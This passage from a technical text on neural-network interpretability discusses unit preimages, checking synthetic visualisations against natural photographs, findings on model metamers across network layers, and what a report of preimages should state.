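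The advantage depends on knowing that the unit is a weighted sum. If we know nothing about the network, no finite set of preimages determines the activation between them. But the theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't show that a typical trained unit's activation varies wildly between the inputs we have tested, and testing more inputs can still give good evidence about such a unit.

### Adding natural images from the same activation band

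One response is to show photographs with the same activation alongside the synthetic preimages. In the altered network, photographs that give unit A an activation near 8 would show feathers while the synthetic preimages show donuts, and this mismatch would expose the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualisations with dataset samples, but warn that even the combination may be unreliable, since other researchers have shown how to manipulate natural examples too. An auditor should at least use photographs that the network's developer didn't supply.

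The photographs should be a random sample from the band, not the ones that best fit the explanation. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's objections to relying on photographs still apply. Synthetic images that disagree with the photographs aren't always wrong. They may show a response that the photographs can't, as (2, 0, 0) did for a unit trained only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ were equal. In that case, we should limit the claim to the kind of input that supports it.

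### What matching a whole layer says about one unit

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise inputs that gave every unit in a chosen network layer nearly the same activation as a natural image did. They made each input by starting from white noise and changing it to reduce the loss ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, where A lists the layer's activations for the natural image and A′ lists those for the new input.

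A successful match had to meet two conditions. First, the two images' activations had to be more alike, on three different measures, than those of random pairs of natural images, using a million such pairs for comparison. Second, the network had to put both images in the same class.

People then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. Metamers from early layers generally looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition declined through the layers and was near chance for the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. All ten standard image networks showed this pattern, and two networks trained to recognise speech gave similar results.

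Adversarial training made the metamers of late layers much more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't have this effect. Tausani and colleagues matched only one output unit at a time, but their adversarially trained network also produced more recognisable matches overall.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks, so the invariances seem to be largely specific to each network and not required for recognising objects. Feather and colleagues also tried penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. This made the metamers easier to recognise, though less than adversarial training did, and their activations tended to match less well. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 images met the conditions for a match at the first layer tested in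 AlexNet.

An exact metamer matches its reference image on every unit in the layer, so if it looks like noise, each unit has at least one preimage that looks like noise. But we can't infer from this what a particular unit responds to, or what its other preimages look like. Recognisable metamers wouldn't show that a unit's preimages are recognisable either, because far more images match on one unit than on the whole layer.

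An approximate metamer may not match the unit we care about. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with an activation of 1 for the photograph. An error of 10% by the formula above could come entirely from one unit whose activation is 0 for the metamer. Anyone who uses a metamer as evidence about a single unit should measure that unit separately.

People's task was also to name an object. A hidden unit might respond reliably to stripes in both a photograph of a zebra and its metamer, even if nobody can recognize a zebra in the metamer.

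### What a report of preimages should state

A reader can judge a set of preimages if the report gives:

- the network, layer and unit, and whether the search matched one position or a channel average, and the activation or pre-activation
- the target and tolerance, with the share of natural inputs that also fall within them
- the activation of every final input, measured after saving and reloading it
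- the starting points, constraints, image generator and diversity term
- how many searches failed, and how the researchers chose the inputs they show
- the smallest and average distances between inputs, measured only where the unit can respond
- results for other units with the same seeds, for a second generator if the search used one, and for a network with random weights
- a random sample of natural inputs from the same activation band
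- how well people or a model could predict activations on inputs set aside in advance, with and without the preimages
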